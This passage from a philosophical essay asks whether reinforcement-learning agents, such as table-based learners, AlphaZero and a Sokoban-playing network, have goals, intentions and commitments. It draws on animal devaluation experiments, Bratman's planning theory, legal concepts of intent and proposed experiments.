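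The choice of what to measure remains open as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that if the possible goals include performing particular actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. Excluding the agent's own actions from the possible goals avoids this, but researchers still have to decide which outcomes to include. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh behaviour against internal evidence when the two conflict, as they partly did in the grid study.

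Researchers must also decide which situations to test. The two noughts-and-crosses programs score the same on ordinary games but differently if the test includes games where a line of three loses. Both results are correct, and neither settles whether the table was trying to win. Someone who only wants to predict the next ordinary game can leave out the altered games, but they have to be included if trying to win involves being ready to play differently when winning requires it.

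## Whether an agent that does not plan can intend

Psychologists who study animals face a problem like that of the two noughts-and-crosses programs. They call a hungry rat's lever-pressing goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects food and wants it, and a habit if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing because pressing was rewarded in the past. During ordinary training the two look the same. This sense of "goal-directed" is stricter than the one used in the scores for goal-directedness, because the behaviour has to depend on what the animal now knows about the outcome and how much it wants it.

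An agent that only looks up stored values seems to act out of habit, so whether it can intend anything depends on whether habitual action can be intentional.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then making it ill, as *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) did with injections of lithium chloride.

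Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups developed an aversion, and later tests showed the two aversions were about equally strong. The spoiled food was also withheld. If the lever had delivered it, the rats could have learned from scratch that pressing was no longer rewarding, as any reinforcement learner would. Instead they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

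After long training on a single lever and a single food, rats fail this test and keep pressing even when the food has lost its value. Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and habits*, suggests that this happens because a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect the food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. The same movement can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another.

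Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that we should explain an animal's action by its intentional states only if experiments show that the action depends on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. It isn't enough that the behaviour is useful. They describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at the signal. When the experimenters arranged for pecking to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, which restarted the pecking. In nature, approaching a sign of food nearly always helps an animal get the food, so the pecking looks sensible unless an experimenter makes it cancel the food.

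Heyes and Dickinson also warn against reading too much into a failed test. A researcher might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to work harder for sugar water. Rats do this only if they have already consumed both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour was mere habit.

### Two ways to value an action

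*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connected this work to reinforcement learning by proposing that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One stores a single number for each action, as temporal-difference learning does. The other works out an action's value when it is needed, by chaining together predictions of what each step will lead to. Stored values are "divorced from the outcomes themselves", so spoiling the food changes the values the second system works out but not the stored ones.

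Evidence from brain damage fits this division. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, still press less for food that has been spoiled, even after long training. Rats with damage to any of several other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, go on pressing even after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues also explain why an animal would need both systems. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact can change the value of every action that leads to it. But every extra step of prediction adds error. Stored values take longer to learn but are easy to use. In their model, the animal relies on whichever system gives the more certain estimate. When they simulated the rat experiments, looking ahead controlled lever pressing at first and stored values took over with practice. When the simulated rat had two actions and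 two foods to keep track of, looking ahead stayed in control, as it does in real rats.

Ashton and Franklin similarly liken model-free agents to "System 1" in people, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking, and model-based agents to the slow, deliberate "System 2". They acknowledge that psychologists accept this division less widely than its popularity suggests. The model of Daw and colleagues gives the comparison some support, because both systems in it serve the same ends. In this model, a habit is a way of getting what the animal wants with little computation, not an irrational impulse that interferes with it.

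### A worthless treasure

The key-and-treasure game allows the same test. Suppose the experimenter makes the treasure worthless and places a fully trained agent directly in front of it ten times. This corresponds to feeding the rat away from the lever. With a step size of 0.5, each visit halves the treasure's stored value, leaving it at about 0.01 after the tenth. The agent doesn't take the key or open the door during these visits, so the stored values of those actions stay the same.

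The experimenter then switches learning off and returns the agent to the start. A model-based agent that has had the same ten visits now predicts no reward from the treasure and recalculates its values.

| | Key | Door | Treasure | Coin | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values before the change | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | Key |
| Stored values after ten visits | 8.1 | 9 | 0.01 | 1 | Key |
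| Values worked out from the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Coin |

The agent with stored values takes the key, like the overtrained rat. If the experimenter switched learning back on, the agent would take the key in six more games before the key's value fell below the coin's.

This result concerns a table, and other model-free agents may behave differently, since a network trained without a model can learn to plan. A reply to the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objects more broadly that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, seem fairly goal-directed even though they are model-free. It suggests a smooth range between habit and goal-directed thought. That is plausible, but skilled play is weak evidence of where an agent falls on that range, since the pigeon's pecking also worked well until the rules changed. The test has to include a change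 that training did not prepare the agent for. If some chests had been visibly empty during training, an agent could have learned a simple rule to take the coin whenever the chest was empty.

### The case for intention without planning

Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can have intentions even if it never plans. They accept that this may seem odd, because people usually associate intention with some planning and an understanding of cause and effect. But people do many things both intentionally and out of habit. An experienced driver brakes at a red light on purpose, usually without deliberating.

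Denying that habits can be intentional has an unwelcome consequence. Schlosser (2019) writes in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* that the standard view in philosophy treats intentionality as the mark of genuine action, while psychologists often claim that most human actions are automatic. If both are right and automatic behaviour is never intentional, most of what people do is not genuine action.

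Ashton and Franklin then turn to criminal law, using the philosopher Antony Duff's definition that a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action may bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not require the person to compare alternatives or work out a sequence of steps, so a model-free agent can satisfy it if the agent has something that counts as a desire and something that counts as a belief.

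They also use a test of failure, under which an outcome is a purpose of the action if the action would count as a failure without it. Bob's fire fails if the insurer refuses to pay, but not if Alice's car survives. The test separates purposes from side effects regardless of how the person reached the decision.

In the key-and-treasure game, training makes this distinction clear. If the agent expects 10 from the treasure and gets nothing, the temporal-difference error is −10, and the learning rule lowers the value of taking the treasure. If a chime that usually sounds when the agent takes the key stays silent in one game, the error is unaffected, so by this standard only missing the treasure is a failure.

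But the standard for success comes from training, and once learning stops, nothing in the table marks a missing treasure as a failure. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent has intention only together with the environment that trained it. This is a large concession, because the question was whether the agent itself acts with a purpose. It also makes the answer depend on the reward, which may not match what the trained agent pursues, as in CoinRun.

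### Ashton's earlier requirements

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists ten conditions that must hold before an algorithm can intend a result. Some concern the setting, such as an agreed notion of when an action causes a result. Others concern the agent, which must be able to choose its actions and predict their results using its own causal model. It must also have aims (preferences about the state of the world) and plans.

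Ashton defines a plan broadly, as a sequence of actions that is predictable before the agent takes the first one. The sequence can depend on what happens along the way. An agent that acts at random while exploring has no plan, and Ashton doubts that it intends the results. But Ashton holds that model-free methods "implicitly make plans", because their expected rewards include information from later situations.

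By this standard, the table agent has a plan, since anyone who reads its values can predict that it will take the key, open the door and take the treasure. But the observer makes that prediction, not the agent, and a maze robot whose programmer wrote out its route would have a plan in the same sense. The requirement for a causal model is harder to meet. Ashton notes that model-free programs may not explicitly predict the results of their actions, and a table of action values contains no such predictions.

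Ashton's definition of direct intent, the legal term for acting in order to bring about a result, has four conditions:

- The agent could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result.

An agent meets the last condition if it explicitly wants the result, or if it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends the second option by arguing that it describes what courts do. If someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head, a court will infer from that choice that the shooter aimed to harm the victim.

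This makes the condition too easy to meet. Suppose a model-based agent predicts that taking the key will sound the chime. It could have taken the coin in silence, so it meets all four of Ashton's conditions and directly intends the chime. The definition by Ward and colleagues avoids this result, because the agent would still have reason to take the key if the chime were guaranteed to sound anyway. Ashton's definition therefore seems too strict for the table agent, which makes no predictions, and too lenient for a model-based agent.

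### Where habits get their purpose

The comparison with human habits is the most persuasive part of Ashton and Franklin's argument, but human habits may get their purpose from earlier decisions. A driver who brakes at red lights without thinking once deliberately learned to do so to avoid a crash, whereas an agent that learns only stored values never made such a decision.

The findings on rats strengthen this objection. In the experiments that Daw and colleagues discuss, lever pressing is usually goal-directed before it becomes a habit. In the key-and-treasure game, the table agent found its first successful route by chance and made every later improvement by adjusting numbers. It had no earlier stage in which it took the key because it expected to reach the treasure.

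Some human habits, however, such as children's habits of speech, don't start with a decision. And some artificial agents have habits that did start with planning. AlphaZero's network, for instance, can play without searching, using habits it learned from planned moves. If habits can get their purpose from earlier planning, this network is a better candidate for intention than DQN, although neither looks ahead when it picks a move.

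People also keep some control over their habits. A dissertation by Felletti contrasts two views, one that habitual actions are intentional because the agent guides or controls them, and the other that they are not intentional. On the first view, the drive is intentional because the driver would notice if something went wrong and could step in. If the driver hears that the office is closed, they can turn round. Sometimes they don't, and end up outside the office on a Saturday when they meant to go to the shops.

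A driver who heads to the office on a Saturday out of habit makes the human equivalent of failing the devaluation test. The driver follows a familiar route very skilfully, but would deny having intended to go to the office. Taking the route normally counts as intentional because it serves a purpose the driver still has. The table agent is like the driver on that Saturday, except that it has no other purpose for the habit to conflict with and no way to notice that the habit has become pointless.

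### Whether a stored value is a belief

Duff's definition also requires a belief. Heyes and Dickinson look for a belief that a particular action gives access to a particular outcome. Nothing in the table has that form, including the obvious candidate, the stored value of 8.1 for taking the key.

A defender could say that the agent intends to get reward from any source and has a simpler belief, that taking the key is worth 8.1. On this view, failing the devaluation test shows only that the belief is out of date. A person who hadn't heard that the chest was worthless would also take the key, and nobody would conclude that they didn't intend to get the treasure.

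This would be a good reply if the agent had missed the change, but it had taken the worthless treasure ten times, and its stored value for the treasure had fallen almost to zero. Its stored value for the key no longer fits with its value for the treasure, and the agent cannot use one to revise the other. We would expect a person who knew that the key was useful only for reaching the treasure, and that the treasure was worthless, to conclude that the key was worthless too.

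How much this matters depends on what a belief is. The philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen have proposed four criteria for beliefs in animals. They look for flexible behaviour and find it in rats, chimpanzees and dogs, according to Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020). A stored value guides the choice between the key and the coin, but it cannot help the agent find another way to the treasure or avoid a treasure it no longer values. It therefore seems closer to a measure of how strongly the agent favours an action than to a belief about where the action leads.

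### Whether reward is a desire

The reward is no better a candidate for the desire. An agent that has stopped learning plays the same way without the reward, so the reward cannot be part of what makes it act when it plays. The agent's stored preference for taking the key does make it act, and might count as a desire on a broad notion of desire. But it would be a desire to take the key, while the definition requires a desire for the result, and nothing in the table represents the key as a means to the treasure.

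Animals' desires also change with their needs. If researchers devalue a food by letting a moderately trained rat eat its fill beforehand, the rat presses the lever less for it, although the food has not changed. A table agent has no counterpart to being full. An engineer could add a measure of hunger to what the agent observes, but the agent would then store separate values for being hungry and being full, and it would need practice in each condition before it behaved appropriately.

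Duff's definition therefore shows that planning isn't necessary for intention, but it doesn't show that an agent with only stored values has intentions. A simple agent could satisfy the definition without searching through long sequences of actions if it represented that taking the key makes the treasure reachable, and went for the key only while it still valued the treasure.

### Legal responsibility

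The law does not settle whether acting from habit is intentional. English judges generally leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury's good sense. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, is more explicit. According to Ashton, a person acts purposely under the Code when causing the result is their "conscious object". Taken literally, this definition excludes the table agent, however purposeful its moves look.

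English law also has the defence of automatism, for people whose bodies move without control by the mind, for example in a spasm or a convulsion. Habitual behaviour doesn't normally qualify. In 1993 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a lorry driver who had drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness had argued that monotonous driving put the driver in a trance-like state. The court held that the defence requires a total loss of voluntary control, and that reduced awareness is not enough.

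The decision gives Ashton and Franklin some support, because it treats driving without paying attention as something a person does. But the charge was causing death by reckless driving, which did not require the driver to intend anyone's death, so the decision shows only that people can be held responsible for behaviour they weren't attending to, not that they intended its results. It also applies better to people than to table agents, because a drowsy driver can make himself pay attention, which a table agent cannot do.

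Under English law, a jury may find that someone intended a side effect they did not want, if it was virtually certain and they knew this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton expects oblique intent to matter more than direct intent for algorithms, because they are more likely to do harm as a side effect than as an aim. But an agent that predicts nothing cannot know that a side effect is virtually certain, so the agents least able to anticipate harm would be the hardest to hold to this standard.

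Courts can consider the programmer's state of mind instead. Ashton describes the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, in which automated programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Because that side's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court considered what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. A frozen table is also deterministic, but its programmer did not choose its moves and may not have foreseen them.

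Sripada (2026) argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no reinforcement learner can be truly responsible for what it does, even if it plans. Suppose an agent's reward function gives it 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where they lead. But it cannot choose them knowingly and competently, because its reward function defines success as getting cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward function also determines what counts as an improvement. Sripada concludes that if its reward function likewise rewarded harm, the agent would not deserve blame for causing it.

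Adding randomness to the agent's choices would only make it less predictable. Engineers could let it choose among several reward functions, but it would need a higher-level reward to do so, and that would be fixed too. They could also reward it for doing whatever morality requires and let it reason about what that is. Sripada replies that another agent might just as easily start with a reward for doing whatever serves its selfish interests, and moral reasoning would then not motivate it. The argument would also apply to people if they are reinforcement learners, which Sripada regards as an open empirical question.

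The argument is about responsibility and does not rule out intention. An agent can choose cheese on purpose even if it could never have come to prefer grapes. The law already separates responsibility from intention in young children. In England, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime but can break a window on purpose.

Sripada's argument also assumes that a competent agent pursues what its reward function specifies. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run right. Sripada could call that a mistake, but this would treat the reward as the agent's own aim, and its behaviour suggests that it had a different one. The worry about responsibility remains either way, because the agent had no more say in the goal it learned than it would have had in a goal of getting the coin.

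## Whether a game agent's plans amount to commitments

The Sokoban network stores moves it will make later, and it plays much worse when researchers erase what it has carried over from earlier steps. But a stored plan is not necessarily an intention, since a person can write down a route to the airport and feel free to ignore it. For Bratman, an intention for the future is a commitment. It settles what the person will do, resists reconsideration, rules out incompatible options and prompts reasoning about how to do it.

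### What an intention does

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that leave many details open. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1992) gives the example of a traveller who intends to fly home on Sunday evening. This settles whether to go, so other people can plan around it. The traveller must still work out how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would work, but it conflicts with an existing plan to meet a friend. The traveller therefore chooses between a cab and a bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost. Beliefs and desires still determine the choice, but only among the options that earlier intentions have left open.

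Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate their activities with one another and over their own lives. Repeatedly reopening their decisions would defeat both purposes.

Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsidered, they might now prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes effort and can upset other plans, so it may be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway. Bratman calls this a "would-change/not-worth-it" case. The earlier intention itself affects what is reasonable, because someone with the same beliefs and desires who had not already chosen would reasonably go to the concert.

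This stability has limits. If the theatre has closed, the person has to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend what one believes is impossible. Bratman also thinks people should reconsider when a change would obviously be worth the trouble, unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement. In less clear cases they mostly rely on habit, because they can't keep stopping to decide whether to reconsider.

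### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

Bratman argues in the 1984 paper that an intention is not just a strong desire combined with a suitable belief. One of his reasons is that people can settle on one of several equally attractive options and then plan around it, even though their desires and beliefs don't favour it over the others.

Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Treating an intention as a desire plus a belief that one will act on it doesn't fully explain this difference, because people can intend to do something without believing they will. For example, a cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubt that she will, because she has forgotten such things before.

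Davidson instead compared an intention for the future to an interim report on what seems best given what one now knows. On that view, an intention is only as stable as the reasons behind it, so the theatregoer has no reason to stick to the plan once the balance of reasons has changed. Bratman replies that this overlooks the time and effort that rethinking takes and the value of being reliable.

Some philosophers still hold that the right combination of beliefs and desires could play every role Bratman gives to intentions. For research on game agents, the test this dispute suggests matters more than the dispute itself. If an agent has a commitment, its earlier choice should affect what it does now, in addition to any effect of its current estimate of what is best.

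### Programs with commitment written in

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for a computer program. Such programs are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working example was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Cohen and Levesque's formal account (1990) defined intention as "choice with commitment", a definition that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses.

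Bratman and colleagues' design stores beliefs, desires, adopted plans and a library of known plans separately. Before the program weighs its options, a filter removes those that conflict with plans it has already adopted. An override lets a conflicting option through if that option looks important enough. The override has to be quick and rough, because if it took as much computation as full deliberation, the program might as well deliberate every time.

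In 1990 Pollack and Ringuette tested such a program in Tileworld, a grid game in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their override let the agent consider a new hole only if its points exceeded those for the current hole by more than a number v. If v is 3 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 5, it ignores a new hole worth 7, however close it is, but considers one worth 9.

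Considering the new hole doesn't mean choosing it. In one version, the agent gave each hole that needed a single tile the value

points / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to tile)

If the current hole is 2 squares away and its tile is 1 square from it, the hole's value is 5/4 = 1.25. If the new hole is 6 squares away and its tile is 2 squares from it, the new hole's value is 9/10 = 0.9, so the agent keeps its original plan.

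This agent is committed in Bratman's sense, at least as far as its behaviour goes. It will pass up a hole worth 7 that it would have chosen if it were starting afresh. But its programmers wrote the filter and chose v. Bratman suggests that designers can pick whatever policy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep a plan that it would obviously do better to drop. He does not recommend this to people who reflect on their reasons, because they would be following a habit for its good results while seeing that this time the result will be bad.

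### Searching again at every move

AlphaZero has no such filter. Its search settles only the next move. The search also produces an expected line of play, but AlphaZero searches again on its next turn and may select a different move. Because it keeps part of its search tree, the expected line starts with an advantage, but that advantage is evidence from the last search, and enough new results will overturn it. The expected line is therefore much like Davidson's interim report.

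AlphaZero can look committed to a plan without having stored a decision to follow it. It may attack the king for twenty moves because each move strengthens the attack, leaving a position in which attacking is again the best choice. Its search also evaluates ends and means together, rather than settling on an end first and then looking for means.

Bratman's reasons for agents to have intentions hardly apply to AlphaZero, because it can run a new search at every move and has no partner who needs to know what it will do next.

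### Options that run until they stop

An agent can commit itself for longer if its choices cover several moves. An option, an idea that Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999, has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The agent learns the value of an option much as it learns the value of an action. If the option runs for k steps, earns a discounted reward R and ends in situation s′, the new estimate of its value is

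R + γᵏQ(s′, o′)

where o′ is the best option available in s′. In the key-and-treasure game, one option might cover both taking the key and opening the door. It earns nothing, takes two steps and leaves the agent at a treasure worth 10, so with γ at 0.9 its value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

In the simplest version, once the agent starts an option, it considers no alternatives until the option ends. If an unlocked chest appears next to the agent after it has taken the key, it still goes on to open the door. The option therefore settles what the agent will do, persists and excludes alternatives. These features alone may not make it a commitment, since a washing machine also runs its cycle to the end.

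An agent that persists automatically could still be committed to its plan, since Bratman thinks that people usually stick to their plans out of habit too. But the option may not respond to evidence that the plan is failing. A person whose key broke in the lock would look for another way in, while an option that stops only when the door opens would keep the agent at the door indefinitely.

Engineers can let the agent interrupt an option whenever another has a higher value. The option then lasts only as long as the agent would choose it again, so this is recalculation rather than commitment. They can also penalise the agent slightly for switching, so that it switches only when the gain is large enough. That comes close to Bratman's theatre case, although an engineer sets the penalty, just as Pollack and Ringuette set the threshold v.

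An agent following an ordinary option also doesn't have to reason about means, because the option's policy already specifies every move. An agent would come closer to Bratman's account of intention if it chose to get the treasure and then worked out which shorter options would lead to it.

### Routes in the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network does some of what Bratman describes, although nobody wrote a filter or a stopping condition into it. Given two equally good routes for a box, it briefly held both, and then one suppressed the other. As in Bratman's case of equally attractive options, the merits of the routes did not decide between them. The suppression also excludes incompatible pushes from the same square. The network also does something like reasoning about means, because the route it has planned for a box determines where it plans for the agent to walk.

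It is less clear whether the network resists reconsidering its plans. It drops a route that turns out to be blocked, as an agent with an intention should, but this doesn't show whether it would keep a workable route if a slightly better one appeared. Erasing its stored plans makes it perform worse, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the network may just need several passes to rebuild them. Someone doing a long sum also does worse if their working disappears, even though they were never committed to the figures they had written down.

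### When the choice of goal becomes fixed

If an agent settles on a goal early, researchers may be able to find the goal in its network before its movements reveal it. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) looked for such information in a cooperative game. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, so each had to go to a different one. The researchers recorded 4,000 games of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained simple decoders to predict from one agent's internal activity which landmark each agent would end up covering.

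Using the first layer of an agent's network, the decoders predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, compared with one third for guessing. They did better than chance from the first step, and their accuracy rose as the game went on. They were generally more accurate at predicting the agent's own final landmark.

This doesn't show that the agents had made a decision and stored it. Their networks had no memory and computed their activity afresh at every step from the current positions and velocities. If a decoder finds the same landmark at steps 5 and 15, that is because the positions and velocities at both steps indicate it. The decoder's accuracy would also rise as the agents approached their landmarks, even if they had become no more committed to reaching them.

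The same study shows that an agent can persist with a goal without having committed to it. In one set of agents, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99% of the games in which each agent covered a different landmark. Matiisen and colleagues then paired it with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of games when the partners left the third one free, but in only 5% when they left the first one free. The agent was following a preference acquired in training, rather than choosing a landmark during the game and sticking to it, and it failed to adapt when its partners' behaviour called for a different choice.

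Later work on Sokoban comes closer to showing a choice becoming fixed, because the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded kept settling while the agent stood still and the board stayed the same. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied is less informative here because they gave it its goal.

### Whether intention comes before planning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning undermines Bratman's account of the order in which people decide things. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. The abstract instead defines planning as using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, planning is a form of deliberation, so an intention can't come before it.

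The evidence comes from tasks in which a person's first choice affects which options they get next. People's first choices depend on how likely each later option is to follow and how large its reward would be, so they seem to evaluate ends and means together. AlphaZero works this way too. Its search identifies winning the queen as a possibility by finding a line of play that does it, rather than by setting that goal first and then looking for a way to achieve it.

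A defender of Bratman can reply that the two sides use "planning" for different activities. Bratman can accept that people imagine outcomes before they decide. The traveller might compare flying on Sunday with flying on Monday, choose Sunday, and still not know how to get to the airport. Bratman's claim is about working out such details after the decision. A task with only two choices leaves hardly any details to work out, so it is weak evidence about longer projects.

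The abstract tries to cover different levels of detail by using options. For example, getting a drink can be simulated as a single unit that includes the fine movements of the arm. But if a person chooses the drink before working out how to move their arm, they have settled the end before the means. The critics could answer that the person has already learned the arm movements and needs no further planning. That is plausible for picking up a glass, but less so for finding an unfamiliar airport.

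The critique shows that a system can plan without first forming an intention, as AlphaZero does. This isn't a serious problem for Bratman, because he bases his argument for intentions on agents' limited time and need to coordinate. An agent that needs little computation to simulate everything that matters, and has nobody to coordinate with, doesn't need intentions.

### Coherence, degrees of agency and rival plans

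An agent can be consistent without being committed to a plan, although the two are easy to confuse. Shea's requirement of unity of purpose is that an agent should not keep undermining its own aims. In Shea's example, a person at a buffet wants both to eat a lot and to have their friends' respect, and would achieve neither if they weighed these aims differently from one minute to the next. A game agent with fixed values can meet this requirement without commitment. It can recalculate at every step and still make the same trade-off, because its values don't change.

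In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A game-playing reinforcement learner has some autonomy, because it acts without being prompted, but low efficacy, because it affects only a virtual world. It can also plan at least minimally, since it has learned to value moves for what they make possible later. Dung connects intentionality with having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and a Sokoban network shows no sign of such reflection. None of these dimensions measures commitment directly, so AlphaZero could score well on planning, which concerns how far ahead a system can plan, even though it reconsiders at every move.

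The philosopher Iwan Williams lists commitment as a separate feature of intentions in the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*. According to Williams, intentions also direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, and guide further planning. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in several of these ways but fall short most clearly on commitment.

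One of Williams's examples is a rhyming couplet by Anthropic's model Claude. The first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude wrote the second line, its network contained a representation of "rabbit", which influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. But representations of other possible endings, such as "habit", were also active and influenced the line, so the network favoured one ending without ruling out the others.

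The Sokoban network comes closer to commitment, because one route suppresses the competing one. But its plans are less abstract than human intentions can be. Its path channels specify moves on particular squares, whereas a person can intend to get a box out of the way without yet knowing where to put it.

### A better treasure halfway

An experiment could distinguish commitment from repeated recalculation by offering the agent something slightly better partway through its plan. Suppose an agent with a memory sets out for chest A, which is six moves away and worth 10. After three moves, chest B appears, three moves away in another direction and worth 10.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, A is now worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and B 0.81 × 10.5 = 8.5. An agent that recalculates accurately will switch to B. A committed agent may carry on to A because the gain is so small.

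An agent that keeps heading for chest A might simply prefer that chest or that direction, so its persistence is not enough to show commitment. The experimenter therefore has to run the test both with the agent's memory intact and with it cleared, starting from the same square with both chests in view. Each time, the experimenter raises the value of chest B until the agent chooses it. The difference between the values of B needed in the two runs measures how much the earlier choice matters.

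| Type of agent | Value at which it leaves A for B | Value at which it chooses B with its memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates at every move | Just over 10 | Just over 10 |
| Committed to A | 12, for example | Just over 10 |
| Runs an option to the end | Never | Just over 10 |

An agent without memory can't show any difference, because it receives the same input in both versions. That excludes the agents Matiisen and colleagues studied, no matter how early their landmarks can be decoded.

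A difference could also come from slow planning. A network like the one that plays Sokoban may need several passes to work out a route to B, and by then the agent may have moved closer to A. The experimenter can check for this by making the agent stand still for a few steps after B appears. If the difference disappears, slow planning is the more likely explanation, though a committed agent might also use the extra steps to reconsider.

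The experimenter should then lock chest A permanently. An agent with an intention should give up on A once it can detect the lock, while an agent running a simple option would keep trying to reach it. Probes of the network's internal states could also test whether an earlier choice filters out alternatives. If it does, the network should be slower to form a route to B when the agent is already heading for A than when its memory has been cleared.

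Whether an agent sticks to a plan will depend on what it has learned. If nothing new ever appeared during training, the agent had no reason to learn when to keep a plan and when to drop it. Training could provide a reason by adding a partner who has to open a gate in advance to whichever chest the agent heads for. An agent that kept switching chests would then often find the gate closed. If the agent learned to ignore slightly better options but still switch to much better ones, and did so even when playing alone, it would have acquired a commitment that nobody programmed.

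Some philosophers would still require more. Bratman describes intentions partly through norms, by which a person who drops a plan for no reason is open to criticism. An observer can say that a game agent plays badly if it abandons its plans at random, but the agent may have no standard of its own by which this is a mistake.

In Sokoban, the experimenter could open a gap in a wall while the agent is pushing a box, creating a slightly shorter route. Clearing the agent's memory would be especially important in this version, because the network doesn't reliably choose the shorter of two routes even when it starts afresh. Keeping to the longer route would therefore be little evidence of commitment on its own.
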